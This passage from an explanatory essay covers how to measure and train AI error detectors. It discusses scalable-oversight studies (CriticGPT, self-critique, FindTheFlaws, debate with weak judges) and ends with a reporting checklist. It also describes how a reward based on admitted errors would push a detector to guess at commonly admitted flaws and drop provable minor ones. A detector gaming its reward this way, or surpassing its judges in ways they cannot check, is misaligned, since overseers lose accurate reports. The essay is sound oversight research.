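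Lijo tested how misplaced trust affected an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs. When the instructions understated the briefs' error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was accurate. The experiment used one AI model and no people, so it does not show how much less carefully a human referee would check.

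Asking people whether a tool makes review easier is not enough either. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper by examining an AI-written critique of it. All four found this easier than a full review, but the feedback included doubts about the critique's reliability. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the narrower spread could be chance, but sharing a critique may also have made their opinions more alike. Measuring review time would not detect that effect.

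### Training and choosing detectors by apparent precision

A biased score can change the detectors if developers use it as a reward in training. In the invented example, a reward that counts only matched flags as correct would penalize 460 flags, and about 230 of those penalties would discourage the detector from reporting real mistakes.

The reward also favours the kinds of mistakes that authors tend to admit. A flag earns credit only if it is right and the author has admitted the mistake, so its expected reward is the probability that it is right multiplied by the probability that such a mistake is admitted. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that authors admit 40% of severe errors and 8% of minor ones. A guess about a severe flaw with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 on average, while a minor miscalculation that the detector is certain of would earn 1 × 0.08 =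 0.08. Training would therefore push the detector towards guessing at the types of flaw that authors often admit and away from reporting minor errors that it can prove.

Ryu and colleagues measured a closely related effect. Their normal reward combines coverage of the reference list with a precision term, for which two AI models judge whether each criticism is sound and whether it threatens a main claim. In one variant, they replaced this precision term with the share of criticisms that match the reference list. Both versions then took the same test:

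| Precision term in the reward | Precision | Coverage of reference concerns | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judged quality** | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| **Matches to the list** | 22.3% | 47.5% | 25.7% |

Rewarding matches halved precision and did not improve coverage. The comparison somewhat favours the normal reward, because GPT-5.4 graded the test and one of the two models that judged quality in training had learned from GPT-5.4. The reference list also consists of good criticisms from human and AI reviews, and authors may not have admitted any of them. It is therefore an inference that training on admitted errors would do similar harm and produce detectors that mostly repeat what authors already acknowledge. The harm could well be greater, because admitted errors are a narrower list than Ryu's.

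Owners' reactions still contain useful information. Zhang and colleagues count a review comment as correct if the developer then acts on it. Across 11 tools, this measure correlated at 0.69 with the share of comments that experts judged to be about real issues. The team also trained a small model on developers' reactions, and it beat one trained on the reversed labels by 6 to 9 points of F1. A model can evidently learn something about which comments developers act on. Such labels are therefore useful for training, but a detector trained on them could also learn not to report valid problems that developers usually ignore.

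The choice of score affects buyers as well. On Zhang's leaderboard of 15 tools, CodeRabbit ranked first for recall but outside the top five for precision, and ten of the tools made the top five on at least one of five measures. A vendor can often find a measure that flatters its product. (Zhang's team have interests of their own. Most of them work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.)

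Developers can still train on known errors if someone also judges the detector's other flags. OpenAI did this for CriticGPT, the code-reviewing model described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors planted bugs in AI-written programs, then rated each critique on whether it caught the planted bug and whether it included invented problems or trivial complaints. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

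### When the detector is better than its judges

Adjudication works less well when a detector finds mistakes that its judges cannot follow. In an invented example, 95% of a strong detector's unmatched flags are right, but judges accept only 60% of the right ones because the mistakes are subtle. A weaker detector's unmatched flags are right 70% of the time, and judges accept 90% of the right ones because the mistakes are simpler. If judges also accept 20% of false flags, they confirm 58% of the strong detector's flags and 69% of the weaker one's, so the worse detector looks better. Correcting for the judges' error rates solves this only if the control flags are as subtle as the detector's own, and someone has to know which of those control flags are right.

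Researchers in *scalable oversight*, who study how people can supervise AI on work that is hard for them to evaluate, have approached the problem by arranging for someone other than the judges to know the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people look for flaws in summaries, with or without critiques from an OpenAI model. People given the critiques reported about 50% more flaws but took slightly longer, so the critiques improved checking without saving time.

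Some of those extra flaws might have been false criticisms that people accepted because the model suggested them. To test this, Saunders's team used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so false alarms did not noticeably rise with assistance. The study also suggested that models sometimes detected a bad answer without identifying what was wrong with it, so a model's written flags may understate what it can detect.

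Two years later, CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT were about as thorough as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs. OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating dropped substantially in only 6% of cases. The gap doesn't cleanly measure how many real errors CriticGPT found, because the 24% comes only from answers it had criticized, and a persuasive but false critique would also lower a rating.

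Both studies used models that are now far out of date. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide harder tests, with solutions that experts have verified or marked with specific errors. The subjects include medicine, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language. A model first decides whether a solution is flawed and then has to identify the flaw. These are some of the results for identifying it:

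| | Best model | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers to medical exam questions** | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| **Statements about surgery** | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| **Statements about Lojban** | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| **Arguments about code with the right verdict but wrong reasons** | 40% | 26% (programmers) |

The best model far outscored a single clinician on the exam questions but matched a panel of three on surgery. The tasks differ, so panel size may not be the only reason for the gap, but anyone claiming that AI outperforms experts should always say how many experts there were and how they worked. The last row is the most worrying for oversight, because even the best model usually failed to find the flaw in an argument that reached the right verdict for a bad reason. Recchia's team tested models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score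 higher.

A stronger detector can help a weaker judge if the detector's claims are easier to check than to discover. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model solve programming problems or logic puzzles, a second model criticize the answer, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. A program could verify the answers independently of the judge. Adding the critic improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five groups of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two groups, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge mostly summarized the criticism without testing it. Five groups are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a tester can check whether it is more accurate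 than the judge and whether the judge tests its criticism.

How a detector presents its findings matters too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right more often (71.3% against 60.5%). Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing people the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When the display included the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. The benefit of the quotations also disappeared as people gained practice. For an error detector, this suggests showing judges the passage and the evidence before the detector's conclusion.

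In all of these tests, the right answer was available from a panel of experts, the person who planted the flaw, or a program. The tests can show that a detector helps people judge work beyond their own ability, but not directly that it would help with work that no expert, experiment or program can check. A claim about such work is an extrapolation, and it is more convincing if the benefit persists as the work moves further beyond the judges' ability.

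### A reporting checklist

Readers need seven items from a test report to decide which claims about a detector it supports. The right-hand column shows these items for the invented example.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| **Label source** | who admitted the errors, where and by what date, and how complete the list is likely to be | 100 admitted errors in 100 papers, probably 15% to 22% of all errors |
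| **Matching rule** | whether a match needs the same place, the same fault or both, and who decides | same fault in any place: 40 matches |
| **Apparent precision** | matched flags, all flags and recall on admitted errors, with precision given as a minimum | 40/500, or at least 8%; recall 40% |
| **Adjudicated sample** | how the tester drew the unmatched flags, how many judges confirmed and how many they could not decide | 92 of 460 drawn at random, 46 confirmed; precision 54% |
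| **Judge reliability** | share of real flags accepted and false flags rejected, how the tester measured them, and the judges' stake in the result | 90% and 80% on 100 control flags; corrected precision 47% |
| **Severity** | share of real flags that matter, and flags read per consequential error | one quarter; about seven flags, or eight after correction |
| **Interval** | range for precision, including uncertainty about the judges | 46% to 62% from sampling alone; about 31% to 63% after correction |
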